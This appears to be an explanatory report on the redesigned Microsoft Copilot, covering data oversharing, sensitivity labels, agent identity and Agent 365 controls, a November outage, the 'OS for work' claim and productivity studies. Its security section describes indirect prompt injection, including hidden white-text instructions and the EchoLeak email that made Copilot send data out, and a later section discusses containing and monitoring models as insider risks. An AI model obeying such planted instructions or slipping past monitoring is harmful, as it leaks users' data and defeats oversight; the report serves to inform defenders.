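Copilot doesn't give anyone access to more files, but it makes the files people can already open much easier to find. For example, a personnel department might have saved a salary spreadsheet three years ago on a SharePoint site open to every employee, where hardly anyone knew about it. An employee who now asks Copilot what sales managers earn may get an answer from that spreadsheet, because Work IQ searches by meaning and doesn't require the file's name or location. IT departments call this problem oversharing.

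Sites and folders open to large groups are the first thing to check. A link that works for anyone in the company is less risky, because the file normally appears in a colleague's search results or in Copilot only after that colleague has used the link.

SharePoint can list sites with unusually broad access, and administrators can hide a site from Copilot and company-wide search while its owner corrects the permissions. Hiding a site is a stopgap, since anyone with the address can still open the files. A small firm can run a rough check by having an ordinary employee ask Copilot about salaries, planned layoffs and board papers.

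### Labels, logs and settings

A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", marks a file and can encrypt it and restrict what people do with it. Copilot can summarize an encrypted file only if the user has the right to copy its contents as well as view it. When Copilot creates a document from a labeled file, the new document normally gets the same label. The same is probably true of Office in Copilot, since it produces ordinary Office files.

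However, the label has to come from a source file. If the account manager types Halden's confidential discount into the conversation, there is no label to carry over, so she has to label the finished memo herself.

Companies can also set policies that stop Copilot from using content with certain labels, but these can fail. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed a bug that had let Copilot Chat summarize confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. The harm was limited because users could already open those emails, but companies that relied on the policies had no protection for them while the bug lasted.

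Microsoft Purview, a system for data protection and compliance, logs who used Copilot, when, and which files it drew on. Microsoft stores the text of the conversations separately, where a company's investigators can search it. In 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot could summarize a file without leaving a record in the log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft has since fixed this.

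Administrators control access to Cowork and to particular models, as well as which plugins employees can add. Microsoft says in its documentation that it doesn't use customer data to train foundation models without explicit consent, so companies have no setting to manage for this common worry.

### Why Autopilot's identity matters

Chat and Cowork act as the user, while Autopilot acts through its own account. The account manager's Autopilot, Robin, can therefore have different permissions from hers. Robin's actions should appear in the logs under its own name, and an administrator should be able to suspend it without locking the account manager out of her email.

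In practice the separation is incomplete. Autopilot has to read its user's inbox to find receipts or chase replies, so it needs some of her access as well as its own. For example, a company should give Robin access to the Halden folder and its user's mail, but to nothing else she can open.

Colleagues can also call on Robin in Teams, which creates a problem that doesn't arise in Chat. Suppose Robin can read the Halden contract, and a colleague without access asks it for the discount. If Robin checks only its own permissions, it will tell him. Microsoft's descriptions of Autopilot don't make clear whose permissions apply, so companies in the Frontier program should test this before they let an agent into a busy channel.

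Someone also has to decide what happens to Robin when the account manager changes jobs. When an employee leaves, the IT department usually closes their account, but nothing similar happens when an agent's work ends.

### How Agent 365 controls agents

Agent 365 is meant to prevent agents from being forgotten in this way. It starts with a registry of the organization's agents, which can include ones built with other companies' tools. An agent can have an identity in Entra, as an employee does, and a named person responsible for it.

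Administrators can then approve or block an agent, choose who may use it and restrict the data it can reach. Agent 365 relies largely on Microsoft's existing security products for auditing. Purview records what agents do with data, and Defender looks for signs of an attack. If Robin downloaded 4,000 files at night, an administrator could see which account did it and block the agent.

After Ignite, Office Watch found that most of the agent controls in Agent 365, Purview, Entra and Intune (Microsoft's system for managing devices) were still in preview. It advised administrators to try them in a test tenant. An "action center" for Agent 365 was due to enter private preview in December.

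Constantin reported from Nadella's keynote that Agent 365 already manages 50 million agents. The figure shows that Microsoft can keep a very large registry of agents, but it doesn't show how many are active, how many can do more than answer questions, or how many have restrictions beyond the defaults. A company will learn more by checking its own registry, starting with the agents that have no owner.

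### Instructions hidden in content

An AI model receives the user's request and the documents it needs as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish instructions from other content. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in a document or email that Copilot is likely to read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Halden could, for instance, send a proposal with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to describe the price as the lowest on the market. The account manager wouldn't see the instruction, but Copilot would read it and might repeat the claim in her brief. The same trick is more dangerous with an agent that can send email, because the hidden instruction could be to forward files.

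In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak and demonstrated that a single email could make Copilot send out data that its user had access to. The attack worked when the user asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the user hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything. The email got past Microsoft's filter partly because its instructions read as if they were meant for a person. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

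Microsoft says it marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, uses classifiers to look for hidden instructions, and blocks known ways of sending data out, such as images that load from an attacker's website. Some actions also require the user's approval.

Marking and filtering reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. Blocking a way to send data out is more reliable, because it works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Narrow permissions help for the same reason, since an agent that can read only the Halden folder can't leak the payroll.

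### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Nadella (2026) extended this reasoning to all advanced models on October 10 in a post on X, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He argued that engineers can trace the behavior of ordinary software to particular lines of code but can't trace a model's behavior to its training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He wrote that a model provider's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for the result.

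He proposed treating models the way companies treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's influence without being malicious. Companies give such people an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. He wanted the controls on a model to sit outside it, where it can't change them, and called for separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it."

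He also insisted that models' reasoning should be readable, but didn't think that was enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of its own reasoning consistently faithful. He wrote that having one model watch another helps but can end in "nested black boxes."

The argument's great advantage is that companies can act on it now, without first working out how to give a model reliably good aims. But the comparison with employees is imperfect. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters most people from stealing data, but it may not deter a model. An agent can also take thousands of actions before anyone reads the log. And limits on access don't prevent harm within those limits. If Robin is allowed to email customers, it can send Halden the wrong offer without breaking a rule.

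Nadella does not present containment as a complete solution. In his post he sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that if alignment doesn't happen, "we are in a world of hurt." Microsoft sells identity, logging and agent-control software, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. That doesn't make the standard wrong, but it is a reason to check whether Microsoft's own products meet it.

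In November, Nadella repeated the case at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney. He said every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to Neely's *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026).

### The draft code of conduct

Nadella's post is about controls around a model. A month earlier, on September 14, Microsoft AI had published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft on how the models Microsoft develops in-house, known as MAI models, should behave. The 37-page draft concentrates on keeping people in control of very capable AI, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

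Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task that it can complete only by working around the rules. An agent that can't submit an expense report without a manager's approval should stop and report that, even if it finds a way to skip the approval.

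At publication, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. It asked the public for comments, and a revised version is meant to guide model development from 2027.

Even a final code would cover only part of Copilot, which runs primarily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies have their own rules for how their models should behave. A customer who picks Claude for a Cowork task would have to rely on Anthropic's rules and the controls Microsoft puts around the model, rather than on Microsoft's code.

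### Which commitments are in force

The code is not in force. Nadella's post sets out seven principles but gives no dates for them, so it is better to compare them with what Copilot customers can use now.

| Principle | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Don't depend on one model or let it check its own work | Partly in force: customers have a choice of models, but a check by a second one is not a general requirement |
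| Keep tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action | Partly in force: Purview logs Copilot's activity, but a log of files used doesn't explain how Copilot reached a result |
| Test the whole system continuously | Partly in force: Microsoft describes threat modeling and penetration testing of its services |
| Let organizations decide what a model can access and do | In force for file permissions; many agent controls are in preview |
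| Audit a model independently of that model | Mostly planned |
| Contain the model and be able to stop it mid-task | Partly in force: administrators can block agents, but it is unclear whether this always stops a running task |
| Disclose failures promptly | In force for service outages; unclear for mistakes by agents |

At Ignite, Microsoft launched the AI Transparency Initiative with 40 organizations to develop open standards, which don't exist yet, for independently checking what models do. According to Constantin, Nadella asked in the keynote, "How can you even trust all this powerful technology?" and answered that "by definition, you can't."

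Customers can test the emergency stop more easily than the other principles. An administrator can give an agent a harmless 20-minute task, block the agent after five minutes and see whether the work stops.

### The outage of November 12 and 13

Microsoft 365 went down for many customers the week before Ignite. In its final post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that affected gateway servers, which direct traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. The defect arose only in the configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows installations.

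On November 12, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had shifted Teams traffic to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The servers should have handled the extra load, but the defect made them stop responding. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which probably made other servers fail in the same way.

The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on Thursday (11:20 a.m. in New York) to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on Saturday, after clearing the email backlog. The severity varied by region and by how people connected, so not everyone lost access for the whole period.

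Email had the worst problems, but Copilot, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive were also affected. So were Purview, Defender and Intune, which meant some of the tools for supervising Copilot had problems at the same time as Copilot.

CNA's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) reported that the outage affected 74 countries and quoted Microsoft as saying the cause was "not related to cyber or AI" activity. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) said no email was lost, but recommended checking that important messages sent on those two days had arrived.

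The defect dated from July, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*), and had therefore gone unnoticed for about four months.

According to Millward, Nadella opened his Ignite keynote by calling the outage a reminder of how critical digital infrastructure is, and acknowledged, "I know we have work to do." IANS's *Microsoft outage* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that testing should have found the bug and that stronger safeguards should have kept a local failure from spreading worldwide. The second point matters more, because no amount of testing will find every bug.

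He also expects more outages, because AI is finding more bugs in software. Each fix changes a system that people are using, and a company that has to install many fixes quickly has less time to test each one.

### When more work starts in one app

Outlook and Teams are separate apps, but they failed together because they depended on the same servers. This kind of risk therefore already exists, but putting Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot can expose more work to it. During an outage, someone with desktop Excel and a copy of the budget on her laptop can keep working, but a colleague who edits the budget only in Copilot probably can't, because he needs Copilot and OneDrive to be running.

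Microsoft has long guaranteed 99.9% availability for its main online services, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A customer cut off for the whole of the November outage had about 33 times that much downtime.

If Autopilot has sent three of five renewal offers when the service fails, it might resume with the fourth, start again from the first or stop altogether. The account manager should check the sent messages before she restarts it, so that Halden doesn't get the same offer twice.

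Companies can prepare for an outage without giving up the Copilot app. They can keep the desktop programs installed, store offline copies of their outage instructions and the files they would need over the next two days, and agree on a way for staff to reach each other that doesn't depend on Outlook or Teams.

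## Does the operating-system comparison hold?

Copilot does some of what an operating system does, mostly for agents, but it can't run without an actual operating system. Nadella's phrase describes where he wants people to start their work better than it describes the software. He had been making similar comparisons for three years.

### From "UI for AI" to "OS for work"

In September 2023, Nadella said people would invoke a copilot "just like you boot up an operating system to access applications", according to CRN's *Microsoft Reveals Copilot, AI Features Across Windows, Bing, Edge*. He also compared it to using a browser to visit websites, so he was describing how people would habitually use Copilot, not how it worked.

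At Ignite a year later, Nadella called Copilot "the UI for AI", meaning its user interface, and "an organising layer for work", as TechRadar's *Major platform shifts are in the air* (2024) reported. In *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (2025), he argued that this layer would matter more once there were "many, many agents doing autonomous work", because people would still need a way to deal with them. His example of Copilot in everyday work was a doctor who has it draft the agenda for a tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss cancer cases.

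On September 25, 2026, the day Microsoft announced the redesigned app, Nadella called Copilot "a new OS for work" in a post on X. He promised that it would cover "every model, every form factor, and every task", as Constantin reported. All three claims are somewhat exaggerated. Employees can pick models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not from every supplier. Copilot runs on computers and phones, but it has fewer functions on some of them. A finance department still needs desktop Excel for its macros.

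Two days earlier, Spataro had made much the same case to customers without mentioning an operating system. He described a "platform" that combines models from several labs, a company's data, and tools for building and governing agents. He argued that models from different labs "fail differently", so relying on one is an unnecessary risk.

A photograph in Kelly's article shows the words "new OS for work" on the screen behind Nadella at Ignite on November 17. In September he had written about something Microsoft was building, but at Ignite he called Copilot "the new operating system for work". His main theme was a "frontier ecosystem" in which organizations turn advances in AI into results. Nadella (2026) didn't mention an operating system when he summed up the ecosystem's aims in *Building the frontier ecosystem*. He listed trust, keeping human ambition at the center, and giving organizations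 control of their own intelligence and learning.

Nadella also told the Ignite audience to think of Agent 365's new spending reports as "an ERP system of AI usage", according to Constantin. Companies use ERP (enterprise resource planning) software to run their finances and supplies. Nadella evidently uses such comparisons loosely. He doesn't appear to have explained the operating-system comparison at length in an interview, so the Bangalore speech is probably the best guide to what he means by it.

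### What an operating system does

When the account manager opens the Halden contract in desktop Word, Windows starts the program and gives it a share of the computer's memory. Windows also divides the processor's time between Word and other running programs. It checks that her account has permission to open the file, reads it from the disk and sends the page to the screen or printer.

Windows also gives developers a standard set of functions to call, so Word doesn't need separate code for every printer. Microsoft has kept those functions stable enough that some business programs from the 1990s still run.

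The table compares these jobs with their nearest equivalents in Copilot. A literal match means Copilot does the same kind of job, a partial one means it does some of the job or relies on another product for the rest, and a figurative one means only the idea is similar.

| Function | Windows | Nearest equivalent in Copilot | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting programs | Loads Word or Excel | Opens documents and apps, and starts Cowork tasks | Partial |
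| Scheduling | Divides processor time among programs | Auto assigns models and effort; Automations start tasks at set times | Partial |
| Managing memory | Gives each program its own working memory | Work IQ selects what a model receives | Figurative |
| Managing storage | Organizes files on the disk | Library lists files that OneDrive stores | Partial |
| Controlling access to data | Checks permissions when a program opens a file | Copilot follows Microsoft 365 permissions; Agent 365 restricts agents | Partial |
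| Controlling devices | Runs the screen, printer and camera | Copilot appears on many devices but doesn't run their hardware | Figurative |
| Giving developers an interface | Provides functions that programs can call | Plugins, Work IQ's APIs and Copilot Managed Runtime | Literal |

Scheduling is a closer match than it may seem. When Cowork splits the Halden brief among subagents, something has to decide which part gets which model and how much effort, much as Windows decides which program runs next. But Windows can interrupt a program after a few thousandths of a second, so one demanding program doesn't freeze the rest. Copilot's shared credits have no equivalent safeguard by default, so a few heavy users can spend a department's whole monthly budget.

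Work IQ's memory resembles an operating system's mostly in name. Work IQ selects what to give a model, a bit like an operating system decides what to keep in fast memory and what to leave on the disk. But a Windows program that reads back something it stored in memory gets exactly what it stored, while Work IQ returns whatever seems relevant and may leave out the one email with the discount in it.

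Copilot does have control over data, but it relies mostly on permissions held in SharePoint and Entra. Those permissions would still apply if a company stopped using Copilot.

Copilot most resembles an operating system in its developer interface. Outside companies can build plugins for Copilot and host apps on Managed Runtime, and Constantin reports that Microsoft IQ offers more than 350 connectors to other companies' systems. It is too early to tell how stable this interface will be. Microsoft is retiring its Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents within a year of releasing them, although those were its own products, not an interface it had promised to developers. A company that wants to build an important app on Copilot should still ask how long Microsoft will support the parts it uses.

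### What Copilot depends on

On a laptop, Copilot runs as an app or in a browser, and both need Windows, macOS or another operating system. On a phone, it needs iOS or Android. Most of the processing happens on Microsoft's servers, which also run operating systems. The November 12 outage, which disrupted Copilot and other services, began with a hidden defect in Windows on some of those servers.

The biggest difference between Copilot and an operating system is that employees can do their work without Copilot, whereas every program on a PC has to go through the operating system to reach the disk or the screen. If a company removed Copilot, its employees could still open Word, but if it removed Windows from their PCs, they could open neither Word nor Copilot.

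A company that uses Copilot therefore still has to buy, update and secure an operating system.

### The case for the phrase

Nadella described an OS "for work", and few office workers think about how an operating system allocates processor time. In Windows, they mostly see the Start menu, the taskbar and a list of recent files. If they start in Home instead, and find the same conversations and documents there on a laptop or a phone, the underlying operating system matters less to them. Yeung (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, describes the aim as making Copilot the layer that connects Windows, Microsoft 365 and the company's other productivity tools.

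Shared context is a stronger argument, because Windows never handled it well. Windows can store an email, a contract and a meeting transcript, and a user can copy text from one to another, but it has no record that all three concern the Halden renewal. Work IQ is meant to find that connection, and Chat, Cowork and Autopilot can all use it. When it works, the account manager doesn't have to re-explain the customer every time she changes tools.

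Other companies also build on Copilot. Salesforce's plugin lets people work on sales records without opening Salesforce. More plugins would make Copilot a more useful place to start, and more users would give other companies a reason to write plugins. Windows became dominant partly through this cycle.

The history of Windows also supports Nadella's comparison. From 1985 until the mid-1990s, the consumer version of Windows was a program that ran on top of another operating system, MS-DOS. Windows wasn't a complete operating system in 1985, but that was a poor guide to its next ten years. Copilot could likewise become more important than Windows, even though it needs Windows today.

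The comparison is limited because other companies' software hasn't come to depend on Copilot as it did on Windows. Windows gradually took over jobs such as managing memory, and developers wrote programs that ran only on Windows. Salesforce, for example, works without Copilot and also offers plugins for Claude and ChatGPT.

### The objections

People can work without Copilot, which is a better reason to doubt the phrase "new OS for work" than the most obvious complaint, that Copilot doesn't look like an operating system. TweakTown's *Microsoft overhauls Copilot once again* (2026) remarked in September that it "just looks like any other application for now." That is accurate, since people open Copilot from an icon and close it like any other window. But appearance isn't a very good test, because Google's ChromeOS looks much like a browser and is a complete operating system.

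Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered this complaint directly. Its closest reply is Spataro's argument that people used to need a different tool for each kind of work and that Microsoft has now, as he said at Ignite, "built one place for all of it". That could equally describe a very large application.

TechSpot's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents* compared the announcement with Project Aion, a leaked Microsoft experiment. Aion would have been a separate operating system built around Copilot, in which people operated programs and created documents by chatting. TechSpot thought Microsoft might have shelved Aion, but noticed that a demonstration video of the new Copilot closely resembled parts of it. The resemblance doesn't prove that the new Copilot grew out of Aion, but Aion does show what a literal Copilot operating system might have been like. The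 product Microsoft released is much less radical, and people can still use Word and Excel by hand.

TechSpot also wondered whether Home, Code and Autopilot would join a "growing trail of shelved AI initiatives". One of its examples, the Copilot+ PC brand for computers that can run AI locally, was premature. TechSpot reported in September that Microsoft and the chipmaker Qualcomm had admitted abandoning the name, but two weeks later Microsoft was taking orders for new Copilot+ PCs, according to *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026).

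The wider concern is reasonable, because companies plan around an operating system for many years and the redesigned Copilot is less than three months old. Yeung notes that when Microsoft built the new app, it retired Copilot Podcasts, Group Chats and Deep Research, consumer features that hadn't caught on.

Copilot is probably most like an operating system's shell, the part people use to start programs and find files. In Windows, the shell includes the Start menu and taskbar. Copilot is a shell with an assistant that can do some of the work itself. Nadella's older phrase, "the UI for AI", is close to this description and more accurate than "new OS for work".

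### Windows as a system for agents

Microsoft was also giving its actual operating system a new role. In November 2025, *Evolving Windows* (Kinnestrand, 2025) described Windows as evolving "from an operating system into the canvas for AI". That month Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, called it an "agentic OS" in a post, which drew a backlash from customers. When Foley interviewed him in September 2026 for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he was rebuilding Windows so that agents could run on it alongside people. He also committed to making it better and more reliable.

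On October 7, twelve days after Nadella's post about Copilot, Microsoft presented this version of Windows at an event in San Francisco. The theme was "hybrid intelligence", meaning some AI tasks run on the PC and others in the cloud. "We're building the OS for hybrid intelligence," Davuluri said, according to Millward. Davuluri also called it the most secure platform for agents. Microsoft said in its announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, that agents "raise the bar for compute, security, and control" as they become part of everyday work.

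The security part was the most finished. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft Execution Containers had become generally available. They isolate agents on a Windows PC, so an agent that sorts invoices, for example, could have access to the invoice folder but not to payroll. Policies for managing some of these containers through Intune were to follow "soon". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said on stage that agents would be a "nonstarter" without this technology. Nvidia makes the chip in Microsoft's new Surface Laptop Ultra, so he had a reason to praise the containers, but companies do need some way to contain agents on employees' computers.

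The hybrid part was further behind. Microsoft planned an experimental preview of HydraFusion, GitHub's system for routing tasks, in Windows that month. The Copilot features that use local data and models were due "in the coming months". Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, presented them as a revival after a period of stagnation.

In Jacob Andreou's example, Copilot could collect the files someone needs for a tax return from different parts of a laptop without using the cloud, which would be cheaper and faster (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). "Copilot now truly understands your PC," Andreou said. In this example, Copilot interprets the request and chooses the files, while Windows reads the disk and runs the model. Yeung expects local processing to hold down companies' AI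 bills as well, since only the harder tasks would need the cloud.

This division of work makes Microsoft's two slogans compatible. Windows runs and contains agents on the PC, and Copilot is where people tell them what to do. If both slogans were literal, Microsoft would have two operating systems for the same job. There is already some overlap, because Auto and HydraFusion both route AI tasks, and it is unclear which will route a request from Copilot that could run on the PC.

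Quickenden (2026), in *Windows, AI Agents and Hybrid Intelligence*, saw the October event as a sign that Copilot was becoming part of the operating system "rather than another application". That would make Nadella's comparison more literal on Windows PCs. It could also annoy people, since Herrera reports that many Windows users had already complained about Copilot's constant presence.

Relying on Windows also conflicts with the promise of "every form factor". The more Copilot depends on Windows to find local files and run local models, the less of it Microsoft can offer on a Mac or a phone, where Apple or Google controls the operating system. A company whose designers use Macs and whose accountants use Windows should try the same tasks on both before assuming everyone will get the same Copilot.

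## How much Copilot is used, and what it does for work

Everyone who uses a computer uses its operating system, but companies pay for Copilot on only about one in 15 of their Microsoft 365 seats. The best available research shows that Copilot saves people time, mostly on email, but there is much less evidence that it helps them finish more work.

### Paid seats

Microsoft first published the number of paid Copilot seats, or licenses for one person each, in January 2026. By July the number had doubled.

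| Earnings report | Paid Copilot seats | Commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Copilot's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 28, 2026 | 15 million | Over 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 29, 2026 | Over 20 million | About 457 million | 4.4% |
| July 29, 2026 | Over 30 million | About 464 million | 6.5% |
| October 28, 2026 | Not published | About 468 million | Unknown |

Only the January total for commercial seats comes directly from Microsoft (2026). Office 365 IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated the July total by adding half a year's growth at Microsoft's annual rate of 6%, and the April figure in the table uses the same method. The October figure applies Microsoft's latest growth rate, 5%, to the year-earlier total of 446 million seats, which appears in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026).

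Microsoft added about 5 million Copilot seats between the January and April reports and about 10 million between April and July. Timing may explain some of that jump, because Office 365 IT Pros points out that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's fiscal year, when customers can get discounts. A new total in October would have helped to settle this, but when an analyst asked for one, chief financial officer Amy Hood confirmed that Microsoft had not given an update.

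The 6.5% share probably understates how common Copilot is among office workers. Commercial Microsoft 365 seats include those of frontline workers, such as shop staff, many of whom rarely write reports or build spreadsheets. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) explains that the Copilot count also leaves out consumer subscriptions and employees who use Copilot Chat without a license. In January, Nadella said companies had "multiples more" Chat users than the 15 million paid seats.

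Office 365 IT Pros suggests reading the July figure either as a sign that Copilot has plenty of room to grow or as a weak result, less than 7% of seats after three years of heavy promotion. Both readings are fair, but Microsoft had sold half of those Copilot seats in the previous six months, so Copilot's slow start is a poor guide to its current growth.

### Seats, users and frequency of use

A seat counts as sold when a company pays for it, even if the employee never opens Copilot. In its July report, Microsoft (2026) announced that the accounting firm EY had deployed Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Copilot, to 400,000 employees. EY's management made that decision, and some of the employees may never have asked for Copilot.

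How much people use Copilot also depends on how many users are active and how often they use it. Microsoft publishes much less about both.

| Measure | What Microsoft publishes |
| --- | --- |
| Seats sold | Totals in January, April and July 2026, but not in October |
| Active users | Growth rates, without a total |
| Frequency of use | Growth rates and comparisons with Outlook and Teams, without an average per person |

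Nadella said in October that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A 50% rise could take daily users from 2 million to 3 million, or from 10 million to 15 million. It could also come from more seats, more frequent use, or both. If the number of seats also rose by 50%, a person with a license was no more likely to use Copilot on a given day than before.

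The comparisons with Outlook are harder to interpret. In April, Microsoft said Copilot's weekly engagement was at the same level as Outlook's, and in July Nadella added Teams to the comparison. He did not define engagement. If it means the share of users who open the program at least once a week, someone who asks Copilot one question a week counts the same as someone who reads email all day.

Nadella also said in July that new customers reach "high usage" within days instead of months. He defined high usage as a month in which more than 80% of a customer's users are active, so an employee may count after using Copilot just once that month. He did not say how many customers reach this level.

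Usage-based billing gives a little more information about Cowork and other metered services. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 30. That shows growing interest in paid agent work, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the agents finished or how good the results were.

Individual organizations can see much more of their own data. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports usage for the 1,000 licenses the department gave out in late 2024. In an average week, 64% of license holders used Copilot at least once, and on an average working day about 30% did. Use averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per person per working day. A buyer who saw only the number of licenses would have had a very different impression of the pilot.

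### A field experiment at 66 companies

The best evidence on what Copilot does for work comes from a randomized experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers for about six months. A lottery gave half of them a Copilot license, so later differences between the two groups should come from Copilot rather than from its users' enthusiasm. The study used Microsoft's records of what people did in Outlook, Teams and Word, which are more reliable than workers' own estimates of time saved.

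Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot license reduced this by 1.3 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They still replied to about as many email conversations as before, and they gained almost four hours a week of email-free blocks lasting at least 30 minutes.

The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that the licenses saved time only for people who became regular users because they got one. The two figures imply that these people were about 36% of those who received a license (1.3 divided by 3.6). If occasional users saved time too, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. For a company considering buying Copilot for everyone, 1.3 hours is the better figure because it includes the people who hardly use it.

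Copilot changed little else. People used it most in Teams, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that some people may have moved more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings because meetings had become more effective.

The results for Word are the most relevant to Office in Copilot. People with Copilot spent about as much time in Word and finished about as many documents as people without it. Regular users completed documents with several contributors about three days (25%) sooner, but they were no faster with documents they wrote alone. These results are less certain than those for email because only 2,525 of the participants regularly used Word.

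Dillon and colleagues think people mostly changed what they could change by themselves. An employee can handle her inbox differently without asking anyone, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or divide the writing differently. The typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so whole teams had little chance to change how they worked.

Use also varied widely between companies. People with a license used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average at one company and 75% at another. Where someone worked predicted their use of Copilot better than how much they had emailed, met and written before. Training or managers' attitudes may explain this, but the researchers had no data on either.

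Three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies, which were keen to try Copilot early. Random assignment keeps the comparison within each company fair, but results could be weaker at less interested companies. The researchers also couldn't read any emails or documents, so they couldn't tell whether the work got better or worse.

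Even 1.3 hours saved a week is worth much more than the license costs. If an hour of an employee's time costs a company $50, a $30 monthly license pays for itself by saving 36 minutes a month. The experiment did not measure what employees do with the time they save, which is harder for a buyer to judge.

### Trials in the British government

The Department for Business and Trade tried to find out whether saved time led to more work. About 70% of the people in its pilot were volunteers, and it chose the rest at random. It asked participants to keep a diary of their Copilot use during one week in November 2024 and to estimate how long each task would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, a 32% response rate, and 82% of the diaries came from volunteers.

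Overall, 72% of the diary writers were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. On average, they were satisfied with 80% of the individual tasks, but with only 54% of those that involved making or editing slides.

The department's method for calculating time savings was stricter than adding up people's estimates. It counted time as a loss if someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot was available, such as making an illustration nobody needed. Most kinds of task still showed small savings, and the largest were in writing and summarizing.

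The department found no evidence that these savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement. This isn't evidence that productivity stayed the same, because the department interviewed only six of those colleagues, and they could easily have missed a moderate gain.

It also watched people do tasks with and without Copilot. People with Copilot made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed corrections, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Only 11 sessions covered the four kinds of task, so the result depends on a few people.

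Larger British trials produced more favorable figures. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 government employees reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). A Department for Work and Pensions trial with 3,549 staff, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025, found gains in efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality of work (Smith, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*). In July 2026, Nadella cited an NHS England trial in which Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day.

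The 1.3 hours a week saved on email in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues comes to about 16 minutes per working day. This doesn't contradict the 26 minutes a day that civil servants reported saving, because their figure covers all their work. But self-reported estimates are less reliable, because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot and may forget the time they spent checking the result.

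### What has changed since these studies

The 2025 studies by Dillon and colleagues and the Department for Business and Trade mainly tested the in-app Copilot with older models. Their data runs from September 2023 to early 2025, before Agent Mode existed. Copilot probably makes much better slides and documents now, so the weak results for PowerPoint and Word are the most likely to be out of date.

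The coordination problem may have changed too, but for a different reason. Companies in the experiment could buy only 300 licenses each, whereas some now buy Copilot for all their staff. If everyone on a team has Copilot, they could agree to replace a weekly status meeting with a summary, which someone with the team's only license could hardly do. The team still has to make that decision, even with better models.

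Microsoft hasn't answered these questions with its newer figures. The April figures for Agent Mode covered tries and thumbs-up ratings, not the time people saved or the mistakes they had to correct. Nadella said in July that user satisfaction had doubled over three quarters, and in October that it had risen by nearly another 20%. These increases may mean that the product got better, but people in the British pilot were already satisfied with Copilot when the department could find no gain in productivity.

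### From faster steps to finished work

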